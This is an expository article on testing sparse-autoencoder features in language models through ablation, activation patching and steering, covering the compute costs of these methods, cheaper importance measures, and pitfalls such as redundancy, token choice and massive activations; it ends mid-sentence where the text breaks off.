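# Testing what a language model's learned features do: causal intervention, its cost, and cheaper measures of importance

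## Learned features and the three ways of intervening on them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by the computation inside it. Research on language models now often uses the *feature* as its basic unit. A feature is one of many thousands or millions of units that a second, smaller network learns from the model's internal activity. Researchers label each feature with a concept, such as "California" or "error in code". The label is a hypothesis, and one way to test it is to change the feature while the model runs and measure how the output changes. Testing millions of features this way is slow, so researchers often rely on measures of importance that take less computation.

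### The residual stream and its neurons

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token's place in the prompt, called its *position*, it keeps a vector (a long list of numbers). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this vector the *residual stream* in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). At any depth, it is the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. Attention layers move information between positions, and MLP layers process each position separately through a large bank of neurons. Both take their input from the stream through a linear projection and add their result back into it. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into one score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. These scores determine the probabilities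 of the next token.

The individual coordinates of the stream have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated the whole stream, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. Neurons inside the MLP layers are more promising units, but a single neuron tends to be *polysemantic*, meaning that it becomes active in several unrelated contexts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles to one another. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model have 100 neurons for each stream dimension they can use to pass information to later layers.

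### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find such directions. It takes an activation vector $x$ from one place in the model and works in two steps. The *encoder* computes a *feature activation* for every feature $i$ in a large dictionary:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is a learned vector of weights, $c_i$ is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. (Some SAEs use a different cut-off.) The *decoder* then rebuilds the vector by adding up one *decoder direction* $d_i$ per feature, each multiplied by its feature activation. The rebuilt vector is never perfect, so the full equation has a remainder:

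$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

The bias $b$ is the same for every input. The *error term* $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the SAE failed to capture. If every $d_i$ has length one, $f_i$ is the distance that feature $i$ moves the stream. Training penalises both the size of the error and the total feature activation, and the second penalty keeps most features at exactly zero on any one token.

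Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% in the error term. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, report that the error was 1–15% of the variance for Pythia-70M, a much smaller model.

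Features seem to be better units than neurons. Templeton and colleagues had a language model write explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then predict activations from those explanations. The features were clearly more interpretable. Most also did not simply duplicate a neuron, since for 82% of the features sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 nodes (features and error terms) accounted for most of Pythia's performance at matching verbs to subjects, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. That comparison somewhat favors the features, because each error term counts as one node although it is an entire vector.

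### The two claims in a label

One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is labeled "California" because the text on which it is active mostly follows a mention of California. The conditions that make a feature active are its *input side*. Its *output side*, or function, is what it changes downstream. For example, when the model has to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the California feature is among the five whose removal most reduces the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". A reader who sees only the label will probably assume that the feature both responds to mentions of California and affects the model's answers about it, but the text used to choose the label supports only the claim about input.

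*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) treats a feature as encoder weights that determine when it is active, paired with a decoder direction $d_i$ that it adds to the stream when active. The standard training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity but has no term for what later layers do with $d_i$, so it doesn't guarantee that a feature's effect will match the text that activates it.

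The text that activates a feature sometimes differs from the text the feature promotes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and finance but pushes the output toward the concept of war. Together, the input and the output effect suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature separate input and output scores. Features with high input scores were relatively ineffective for changing the model's text, even when they looked relevant to the target concept.

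In other cases, a feature's effect on the output matches the inputs that activate it, but confirming this takes separate experiments. Templeton and colleagues studied a feature that is active on misspelled variables in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. They concluded from this only that the feature responds to errors in code. They then set it to a high value on a correct program, and the model produced an error message.

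### The effect metric

To compare interventions, a researcher needs a single number that summarises the output. This is the *effect metric*, $m$. A common choice is the difference between the logits of two possible next tokens. With invented numbers, suppose the model gives "Sacramento" a logit of 14.0 and "Albany" 11.5:

$$m = 14.0 - 11.5 = 2.5$$

After the researcher removes the California feature, the logits are 12.4 and 11.9, so $m$ is now 0.5. The *exact effect* of the intervention is the new value minus the old one, here $0.5 - 2.5 = -2.0$. A logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, so "Sacramento" was about 12 times as likely as "Albany" before the change and is about 1.6 times as likely after it. Raising or lowering all logits equally changes neither the logit difference nor the probabilities.

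The metric determines which effects the experiment can detect. A feature that raises the scores of both city names equally has no effect on this $m$, even if it strongly steers the model toward naming a city. Templeton and colleagues found that using other comparison tokens could reveal features related to trivia questions or geography in general.

### Ablation, activation patching and steering

The three standard interventions share one procedure. The researcher runs the model up to the layer where the SAE sits, computes the feature activations, and replaces $f_i$ with a new value $f_i'$ at one or more positions. The decoder rebuilds the vector, the researcher adds the original error term back, and the rest of the model runs on the result. Everything but feature $i$ cancels, which leaves a short formula for the edited activation:

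$$x' = x + (f_i' - f_i)\, d_i$$

The interventions differ in where the new value comes from.

| Intervention | New feature activation | Vector added to $x$ | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation to zero | $0$ | $-f_i\, d_i$ | the prompt alone |
| Ablation to the average | $\bar f_i$ | $(\bar f_i - f_i)\, d_i$ | a set of reference prompts |
| Activation patching | $f_i^{\mathrm{patch}}$ | $(f_i^{\mathrm{patch}} - f_i)\, d_i$ | a contrasting prompt |
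| Steering | $f_i + \alpha$ | $\alpha\, d_i$ | a chosen strength $\alpha$ |

*Ablation* measures what a feature contributes on a given prompt. If the feature is inactive, ablating it to zero changes nothing. The size of the edit is a poor guide to its effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating one feature raised this to 0.403, so the feature had been suppressing the correct answer. Ablating another moved the activation four times as far but made almost no difference. Guo and colleagues picked this prompt after the fact as an illustration, so it shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

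*Activation patching* uses two prompts that differ in one respect. Marks and colleagues give the pair "The teacher" and "The teachers", with the metric $m = \log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on "The teachers" and store the feature activations.
2. Run it on "The teacher" and record $m$.
3. Run it on "The teacher" again, this time with feature $i$ set to its stored value, and record the new $m$.

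The exact effect is the third step's $m$ minus the second's:

$$m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid f_i = f_i^{\mathrm{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $x_{\text{clean}}$ is the prompt "The teacher". If the feature is active on plural nouns, patching turns it on in a singular sentence, and a positive effect means that the feature pushes the model toward "are". Unlike ablation, patching can test a feature that is inactive on the original prompt. But patching does not change a feature that is equally active on "teacher" and "teachers", so it leaves out whatever the two prompts have in common.

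*Steering* needs no second prompt, because the researcher picks the strength. A variant called clamping holds the feature activation at a fixed value $c$, so that $\alpha = c - f_i$ at each position. Templeton and colleagues clamped features at every position, usually to between −10 and 10 times the highest activation they had observed. In one experiment they clamped a feature that is active on functions that add numbers to five times its maximum while the model processed a function that multiplies. The model gave 3 as the result for inputs 1 and 2, and described the function as returning a sum. Interesting changes typically required values outside the feature's normal range, but values around 100 times the maximum made the model output nonsense, such as a single token repeated forever.

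All of this depends on adding the error term back. Otherwise the model would lose $\varepsilon(x)$ along with the feature, and the measured change would combine the effects of both losses. Losing the error term can have the larger effect. Marks and colleagues found that removing the errors of the residual-stream SAEs severely disrupted the model. Subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the original activation, as *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) does, is equivalent and avoids inserting the reconstruction.

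Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, solve the problem differently. They run the model on the SAE's reconstruction twice, with and without the feature, and compare the runs. The edit still adds $-f_i d_i$, but to the reconstruction instead of the original activation. Because later layers are nonlinear, the two methods may give different effects, and results from reconstructed activations apply to the original model only to the extent that the reconstruction is accurate.

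### Forward passes, backward passes and gradients

A *forward pass* is one run of the model from prompt to logits. Measuring an edit's exact effect takes two forward passes, one without the edit and one with it.

The *gradient* of the metric $m$ with respect to an activation vector $x$ is a list of slopes, one per coordinate. Each slope is the rate at which $m$ would change if that coordinate grew very slightly and the others stayed fixed. A *backward pass* computes these slopes by starting from $m$ and working back through the layers, applying the chain rule of calculus at each. One backward pass gives the slopes for every coordinate at every position, in every layer it crosses. The slopes describe the effects of tiny changes, but ablating a strongly active feature is a larger change.

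A common rule of thumb is that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Most of the compute goes to matrix multiplications. The forward pass multiplies a layer's inputs by its weights once, while the backward pass needs two products of the same size, one for the gradients with respect to the inputs and one for the gradients with respect to the weights. Epoch AI's *backward forward FLOP ratio* gives a ratio between 1:1 and 3:1 depending on the network, with 2:1 typical for deep networks trained on large batches. *CWM* (2025) gives the same 2:1 ratio for the linear layers of a transformer, with 2 operations per weight and token in the forward pass and about 4 in the backward pass.

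The rule comes from training, which needs gradients for the weights as well as the activations. Interpretability work leaves the weights fixed and needs only the activation gradients. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) counts the backward pass through a frozen output layer as equal in compute to its forward pass. By the same reasoning, a backward pass through a fully frozen model takes about as much compute as one forward pass, provided the software skips the weight gradients, so the rule's figure of two is a cautious estimate.

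An intervention directly tests a feature's effect on the model's output by changing the feature and measuring the result, but it tests only one feature at a time. Gradients, activation statistics and the SAE's own weights can rank all the features in a dictionary without intervening, using a small fraction of the compute. The usefulness of these rankings depends on how well they predict the exact effects of intervening.

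## What an intervention shows that observation cannot

A researcher can record every feature's activation and the model's outputs on millions of prompts without changing anything inside the model. These records show which features are active when the model behaves in a certain way, but they may not show what would happen if one feature changed while the others stayed the same.

### A perfect correlation with no effect

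Guo and colleagues give a very small example. Write $H$ for an activation vector and $F(H)$ for the effect metric that the rest of the model computes from it. Suppose that $H$ has two coordinates, which are equal on every prompt, and that the output is simply the second one:

$$H = (X, X), \qquad F(H) = H_2$$

A researcher looks only at the first coordinate and fits a *linear probe*, meaning a straight line that predicts the output from the activation. Since the first coordinate and the output both equal $X$, the line has a slope of exactly 1 and fits perfectly. The probe therefore implies that raising the first coordinate by 1 will raise the output by 1. In fact nothing happens:

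| | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Prompt B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Prompt A with the first coordinate raised by 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

On natural prompts, the first coordinate predicts the output only because it always matches the second. The intervention changes one without changing the other. Something similar can happen in an SAE, because training sometimes spreads one concept over several features whose activations rise and fall together. A feature with no influence on the answer can then correlate with the answer as strongly as the feature that produces it.

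More prompts of the same kind would not help. The data would look the same if the output were the first coordinate, or the average of the two, or any function of the form

$$F_t(H) = H_2 + t\,(H_1 - H_2)$$

On every natural prompt $H_1 - H_2$ is zero, so the value of $t$ doesn't affect the output. But raising the first coordinate by 1 changes the output by $t$, which could be any number, positive or negative.

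### Two models that agree on all the data

Guo and colleagues prove that the same problem arises in general. Let $V$ be the set of all directions that one can build by combining differences between observed activations. Take a vector $\zeta$ at right angles to everything in $V$, and let $h_0$ be one of the observed activations. Now compare the original function $F$ with

$$F_\zeta(h) = F(h) + \zeta \cdot (h - h_0)$$

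If $h$ is an observed activation, then $h - h_0$ lies in $V$ and the added term is zero. The two functions agree on every recorded prompt, so any correlation, difference in averages, rank test or probe coefficient computed from the records is the same for both. But if an intervention adds a vector whose average over the prompts is $\bar u$, its average effects under the two functions differ by $\bar u \cdot \zeta$. Unless $\bar u$ lies in $V$, $\zeta$ can be chosen to make this difference any number, so the records do not determine the size or the sign of the average effect. In the two-coordinate example, $V$ is the diagonal line, $\zeta$ is $t(1, -1)$ and the edit is $(1, 0)$, which gives a difference of $t$.

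This matters most when prompts are few. A set of $n$ prompts spans at most $n - 1$ directions, while the activation has hundreds or thousands of coordinates at each position. Guo and colleagues compared at most eleven similar prompts at a time, and nearly all of a typical steering edit in their experiments lay outside the observed directions.

The result has limits. It assumes that the rest of the model could be any function in a broad class, but a researcher with access to the weights knows the particular function and can compute its gradients. A large, varied set of prompts may also span the whole space, in which case no such $\zeta$ exists.

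Even then, a score for a single feature can be wrong. If the second coordinate were $X$ plus a little independent noise, a regression on both coordinates would correctly attribute the whole effect to the second, but a regression on the first alone would still have a slope of 1. Curvature can also cause errors, as in Guo and colleagues' example of $F(x) = x^3$ observed only at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$. The line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the function's slope at each point is 3, so the line predicts a third of the true effect of a small step.

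*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places this problem in Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. The hierarchy has three levels: association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactuals (for this particular input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one level does not support claims at the next. A feature label written by a language model counts as association even if it accurately predicts when the feature is active on new text. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take about half of them as stronger than their evidence. They judged this partly by assigning verbs such as "encodes" to a level, so the figure describes how researchers word their claims and does not show that half the findings are wrong.

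### What ablation, patching and steering each support

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) summarises the usual reading, in which ablation suggests that a feature is *necessary* on some set of inputs and steering suggests that it is *sufficient* in some context. The behaviour depends on a necessary feature, and adding a sufficient feature can produce the behaviour. Activation patching tests whether a feature carries the difference between two prompts. All three results apply only to the inputs and edits that the researcher tried.

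A feature can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient, and vice versa. Suppose two features, A and B, control a behaviour. In one model either feature alone is enough to trigger it, and in another both are required.

| | Either feature is enough | Both features are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate A when both are active | behaviour stays | behaviour stops |
| Patch A in when neither is active | behaviour starts | nothing happens |

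Ablation alone in the first model, or patching alone in the second, would suggest that A does not matter. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified single-block model. In that model, a component's patching effect depends on how much the component differs between the two prompts, its ablation effect depends on its level on one prompt, and neither effect sets a limit on the other.

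Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, measured both sides in real models. They paired prompts that show a behaviour with matched prompts that do not. Let $B_1$ be the average amount of the behaviour on the first group and $B_0$ the average on the second. Copying a feature's value from each prompt into its partner changes these averages to $B_1'$ and $B_0'$. The two scores are

$$\text{installation} = \frac{B_0' - B_0}{B_1 - B_0}, \qquad \text{removal} = \frac{B_1 - B_1'}{B_1 - B_0}$$

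The installation and removal scores both come from activation patching, applied in opposite directions. An installation score of 1 means that the feature's value alone reproduces the whole difference, and a removal score of 1 means that taking the value away eliminates the difference.

Most of Che and Li's tests concern whether a model declines to answer questions about people, films, cities or songs it does not know. Earlier research had identified one SAE feature more often active on unknown names and another more often active on known ones. Che and Li tested both, along with a *known–unknown direction*, the difference between a model's average activations on known and unknown names. For comparison, they also tested 147 features that Marks and colleagues had linked to matching verbs with subjects.

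| What they patched | Model | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 subject–verb features together | Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Known–unknown direction | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Known–unknown direction | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| "Unknown name" feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| "Known name" feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The subject–verb features work well both when installed and when removed. In Llama, installing the direction nearly reproduces the behaviour, but removing it has little effect, perhaps because later layers compensate. This looks like the case where either feature is enough. In Gemma, removal has the larger effect, as one would expect if the behaviour also needs something else. The effects of the two single features were too small to distinguish from zero with 148 pairs of prompts.

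Yet adding a large multiple of the "unknown name" feature's decoder direction raised the share of questions that the model declined from 33% to 79%. Che and Li then set the feature, at the name's last token only, to a value near the top of its natural range, and the share rose by just 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting it far above that range at the same token raised the share by 12 points. Steering therefore showed that enough of this direction can make the model decline questions, but not that the model ordinarily relies on the feature to do so.

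Patching gave a clearer result for the "known name" feature. Gemma answers questions about a video game more accurately when the prompt says "Battlefield Play4Free" than when it says "BFP4F", and over 500 such pairs the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. The feature is also more active on common names, so it might carry the improvement. Copying the whole activation from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 points, so the activation contained the information behind the improvement. Copying only the feature's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points, so this feature was not carrying that information.

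Joshi and colleagues argue that necessity is a counterfactual claim, so showing it takes more than an average intervention effect. This is a smaller obstacle in a language model, because a researcher can rerun the identical prompt with the feature ablated. Choosing the replacement value for the feature is harder. Showing that the feature is the *only* mechanism is harder still, because the researcher must rule out other routes to the same output.

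### Checking the change against the label

A feature can pass all of these tests and still have the wrong label. If ablating the California feature makes "Sacramento" less likely, the feature affects that answer, but it might represent American states in general, capital cities, or the west coast. If the label is right, ablating the feature should also affect answers about California's governor or largest city, and leave answers about the capital of Texas mostly unchanged. The label is too narrow if the California and Texas answers change equally, and too broad if only the Sacramento answer changes.

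The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) calls for contrasts on new text and a demonstration that the label fits the feature better than it fits neighbouring ones, because a successful edit shows only that the edit had an effect, and the unedited model may reach the same output by another route. New prompts also matter because, as Hoang and colleagues point out, earlier studies found that the effect of steering varies with the input and is sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

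The strength of the edit can also change what a feature appears to mean. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes a feature that would be labeled "AI self-disclaimer" based on the texts that activate it most strongly. At higher steering strengths, the model's output was qualitatively different from what that label suggests.

The other half of the check is whether the edit spares unrelated outputs. This is partly a practical matter, since *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering with SAE features improved the safety behaviour it targeted but made the model worse at unrelated tasks. It also bears on the label, because an edit that damages the whole computation will change the target output along with everything else. One way to measure this is a *specificity ratio*:

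$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{change in the target output}}{\text{average absolute change in the other outputs}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the target changed about as much as the other outputs. The ratio depends on which other outputs the researcher measures, so a feature can look specific simply because the researcher left out the other outputs it affects.

### SAE features against a supervised dictionary

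When an SAE does poorly on such tests, it is hard to tell whether the SAE is at fault or the test was too demanding, because nobody has a list of the concepts a real model uses. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) built a standard of comparison for one task, in which GPT-2 Small should continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had traced the attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) that do this and found that three attributes matter: the name that is the answer, the repeated name, and which of them comes first.

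Makelov and colleagues made one vector for each value of each attribute by averaging. For the answer "Mary", with $a$ as the activation:

$$u_{\text{answer}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{answer} = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

Adding a prompt's three vectors to the overall average approximates the prompt's activation. The vectors come from a *supervised* dictionary, in which every vector's meaning is known from the start. They then compared SAEs with this dictionary in three ways.

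The sufficiency test replaced the activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much of the usual logit difference between the two names (about 3.3) remained. The necessity test kept only the average activation and the reconstruction's error term, and checked whether performance fell as far as it does with the average alone. Standard SAEs did well on both tests when trained on data from the task itself, but not when trained on general web text. Both tests evaluate all the features together, so they reveal little about any one of them.

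The control test measured whether an edit could change one attribute, such as the answer name, and leave the other two alone. With the supervised dictionary, this means subtracting one vector and adding another. An edit succeeded if the model then predicted the same next token as it did when given the real activation from a prompt with the new name. For the SAEs, Makelov and colleagues allowed changes to only two features. They also measured how much of the activation the edit removed, because an SAE with a separate feature for every combination of attributes could pass by replacing everything at once. Standard SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary. Two newer designs, gated and TopK SAEs, were competitive with it. They did better when an algorithm picked the features that brought the activation closest to the target than when features were chosen by how well their activations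 matched the attribute.

Makelov and colleagues compared the prompts that activated each feature with the prompts that a proposed label covers. They measured the match with the F1 score, which combines the fraction of the feature's active prompts that fit the label with the fraction of the label's prompts that activate the feature. Many features scored above 0.8, which guarantees that both fractions are at least two thirds. The researchers describe this part of their work as exploratory.

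The favourable control results come from SAEs trained on the task's own sentences, whereas most published SAEs are trained on broad text. Makelov and colleagues also tested TopK SAEs trained on general data, using a different task and a small model trained on children's stories. In that test, changing as many as eight features did not match the effect of the supervised vectors. The method also requires researchers to choose the right attributes. This is feasible for sentences built from a template but much harder for open-ended text.

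Makelov and colleagues also found that an SAE can miss something the model uses. In one attention head, ablating the information about either name changed the logit difference by about 0.5, so both names mattered. In the best settings, the SAEs had a reasonably matching feature for 85% of the answer names but only 10% of the repeated names. The vectors for the answer names were slightly longer, and when the researchers shrank them, more features for the repeated names appeared. A researcher who ablated every feature in such an SAE would still learn little about the repeated names, because most of them have no matching feature.

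### An audit with known concepts

In a small enough artificial network, the true concepts are known exactly. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a toy network to compress 32 artificial concepts into 8 dimensions and then reconstruct them. The network kept 22 concepts and dropped the 10 least important. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 features on the 8-dimensional activations. A good SAE allowed 4 active features at a time, and a deliberately degraded one allowed 13.

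For each of the 22 concepts, Bal found the SAE feature whose decoder direction had the highest *cosine similarity* to the concept's true direction. This score is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Bal ignored its sign, so an exactly opposite direction also counted as a perfect match. Bal then ablated the matched feature on inputs that contained only that concept. Ablation had no effect for 2 of the 22 concepts in the good SAE and 17 in the degraded one. In those 17 cases, the matched feature was not active on any of the 500 test inputs, so there was nothing to remove.

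Only one of the 17 features met a common standard for a match, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, although the paper's abstract describes them all as meeting it. Most of the others were poor matches. In a later run with stricter control over randomness, 18 of the degraded SAE's matches met the standard, and 3 of those had no ablation effect. For the good SAE, 2 of 22 again had no effect.

In the later run, the matches that had no effect were nearly perfect by cosine similarity. They arose because the toy network stored some pairs of concepts as opposite directions along a single line, which saves space. The SAE learned one feature for such a line. Feature activations cannot be negative, so the feature was active for only one of the two concepts. In the good SAE, for example, one feature was active on every test input for concept 1 and on none for concept 8, though its absolute cosine similarity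 to concept 8 was 0.9997.

Steering still worked on these concepts. When Bal pushed the same feature in the negative direction, the output for concept 8 rose 310 times as much as the other outputs changed on average. Across the five such cases in the two SAEs, this ratio ranged from 143 to 310, and the ablation effect was exactly zero in all five. Monitoring the feature would never reveal concept 8, even though steering with it could turn the concept on.

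Much of this was detectable without an intervention. A signed similarity score would have rejected the opposite matches, and counting how often each feature is active would have identified every silent one. But finding out that the silent features could still steer the output required an intervention.

The audit is also very small. The later run covers one toy network and two SAEs, each trained once, and its split between ablation and steering is based on five pairs of concepts. Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using hand-written prompts to define 83 concepts and a looser similarity threshold of 0.5. Seven concepts had a matching feature that met the threshold, and one of those seven features was never active when its concept was present.

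## How an intervention result can mislead

Researchers judge measures that take less compute by comparing them with exact effects, so any flaw in the exact effects carries over into that judgement. An exact effect correctly records how much the metric changed after the edit, but it may provide little evidence of how the model uses the feature when nobody is editing it.

### Redundancy

Ablation understates a feature's importance when something else can take over its role. An SAE may split one concept across several features in the same layer, so removing one leaves the rest in place. The same information may also be present at other tokens, and a later attention layer can copy it from there. Later layers may also change their output to compensate for the loss, which researchers call *self-repair*.

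Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, looked for redundancy in GPT-2 Small with the same kind of two-name sentences that Makelov and colleagues used. An SAE trained on layer 9 had, for each of 16 names, a feature that was strongly active when that name was the answer. Ablating one of these features lowered the logit difference between the two names by 0.67 on average when its own name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. Munigety then ablated several at once:

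| Features ablated | Average logit difference | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

Munigety concludes that the model has redundant routes to the answer, which may be true, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Accuracy is an insensitive measure here because a lead of 3.7 logits can shrink a lot before the wrong name wins. The ten most selective features also belong to ten different names, so ablating all of them removes about one relevant feature from each prompt, rather than ten copies of the same information. A more direct test would ablate every feature that might carry a single name and compare the joint effect with the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone. If the joint effect is much larger, the features were compensating for one another.

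The amount of redundancy also depends on the SAE. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to a single word and its variants. Some of their SAEs were TopK SAEs, which allow at most $k$ features to be active on any token. In layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, with dictionary size held fixed, ablating a single-word feature lowered the logit of its word by 0.036 on average when $k$ was 100 and by 0.152 when $k$ was 25. With fewer features active, each one probably carries more of the activation, so removing it has a larger effect.

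Cho and colleagues also tested for redundancy within a layer. They applied the unembedding to that layer's activation before and after ablation, and checked whether the word's rank stayed within about twice its original value. The rank did so for 96–98% of features in the LlamaScope family of SAEs, but for only 62–71% in the GemmaScope SAEs for Gemma 2. They interpret a high percentage as a sign that other features compensate. However, the unrelated features they used as controls passed this check at least 99.96% of the time, so a stable rank could also mean that the feature never had much influence on that readout.

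Steering can help when features are redundant, because adding a signal can produce a visible effect even if other features carry the same information. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) uses steering for this reason to study how Gemma-3-4B represents its assistant character and role-played personas. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour it was known to be tied to. But, as with Che and Li's "unknown name" feature, a steering effect does not show that the model normally relies on the feature.

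### Position and edit size

A feature is usually active at many tokens, so a researcher has to choose where to ablate it. Researchers commonly choose the token where the feature is most active. That token depends on the SAE as well as the model, so a researcher may measure nearly the same feature at different tokens in two SAEs.

*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) trained six SAEs on Gemma-2-2B from the same random starting point, changing one training choice at a time, such as the learning rate. Because of the shared start, feature number 500, for example, should represent roughly the same thing in all six. But a given feature was most active on the same token in two SAEs only 13.9% of the time, while picking at random among the tokens where the feature was active would give 3.5%. Agreement fell from 18.1% with 96 text sequences to 10.0% with 1,536, because more text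 offered more tokens to choose from.

The problem also affects SAEs that other researchers use. Noël matched features between pairs of Google's published Gemma Scope SAEs. Among matched features with almost identical decoder directions (cosine similarity above 0.9), 40–48% had different top tokens in the two SAEs.

Noël tested how much this matters by ablating the same features in all six SAEs and measuring the *KL divergence* between the model's next-token probabilities with and without each feature. The divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. One part of the variation in these effects, the *feature-by-dictionary* component, measures how much the features' relative importance differs between SAEs. Most of this difference disappeared when every SAE was measured on the same tokens.

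| Model | Each SAE at its own top tokens | All SAEs at shared tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.6% of variance | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.9% | 2.4% |

The 0.0% means the component was too small to distinguish from zero. A second rule for choosing the shared tokens again gave 0.0% for the larger model but 6.3% for the smaller one, so the size of the improvement depends partly on the rule. The comparison covers only features active at the same tokens in all six SAEs, 93 in the larger model and 53 in the smaller.

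In an earlier analysis of Gemma-2-2B, Noël found that 67.4% of the variation was between different tokens for the same feature in the same SAE, much more than the modest 7.6% here. The token's position in the text and the strength of the feature there explained almost none of this variation, so no simple correction is available. One measurement at one token is therefore a poor summary of a feature. Averaging over every token where the feature is active, as Cho and colleagues did, avoids choosing a token arbitrarily. When researchers compare a proxy with exact effects, they should compute both at the same tokens.

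Rewording the prompt can change an effect as much as moving to another token. Munigety rephrased the sentences about the two names ("it was Mary who handed a book to" instead of "Mary gave a book to"). The name features stayed nearly as active, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. For the name "Sid", the effect fell from 0.85 to 0.08.

The size of the edit causes a separate difficulty, because ablation makes a bigger change when the feature is strongly active. In Noël's data, the median edit had a length of 3.60 for the tenth of features that were active least often and 14.76 for the tenth that were active most often. Noël compared the rarest tenth with features of similar frequency in an untrained, random dictionary:

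| Measure of effect | Ratio of trained to random | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.68 | 0.46–0.96 |
| KL divergence divided by edit length | 1.69 | 1.17–2.50 |

Rare features appear to matter less than random ones in the first row and more in the second, even though the features and ablations are the same in both. Frequent features at first seemed more important than rare ones, but once Noël accounted for edit size, a feature's frequency no longer predicted its effect.

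Both measures are valid. The undivided effect measures how much the feature contributes at its usual strength, while the divided effect is closer to a measure of how sensitive the model is to the feature's direction. Dividing by the edit's length is only a rough correction, because for small edits the KL divergence grows with about the square of that length. A proxy that predicts one of these measures well may predict the other badly, so any reported score should be labeled with the measure it refers to.

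### When one direction dominates the activations

At a few tokens, some coordinates of the residual stream take values far larger than the others. These *massive activations* can make most of the variation in the stream lie along one direction, the *first principal component* (PC1). In the middle layer of GPT-2, PC1 accounts for 97% of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that this concentration of variance can fill the top of an ablation ranking with features that exist only because of how a particular training run went.

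In one study, researchers trained TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations with different random seeds and ranked the features by how much ablating each one increased the model's prediction loss. They counted a feature as recurring if another run had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The most important features were less likely to recur than features picked at random. On average, 47 of the top 50 did not recur in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

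The cause is a kind of cancellation. Suppose the activation contains a large component of length $a$ along PC1, whose direction is $v$. An SAE could represent it with one feature pointing along $v$. It could also use two features that point mostly sideways, in opposite directions:

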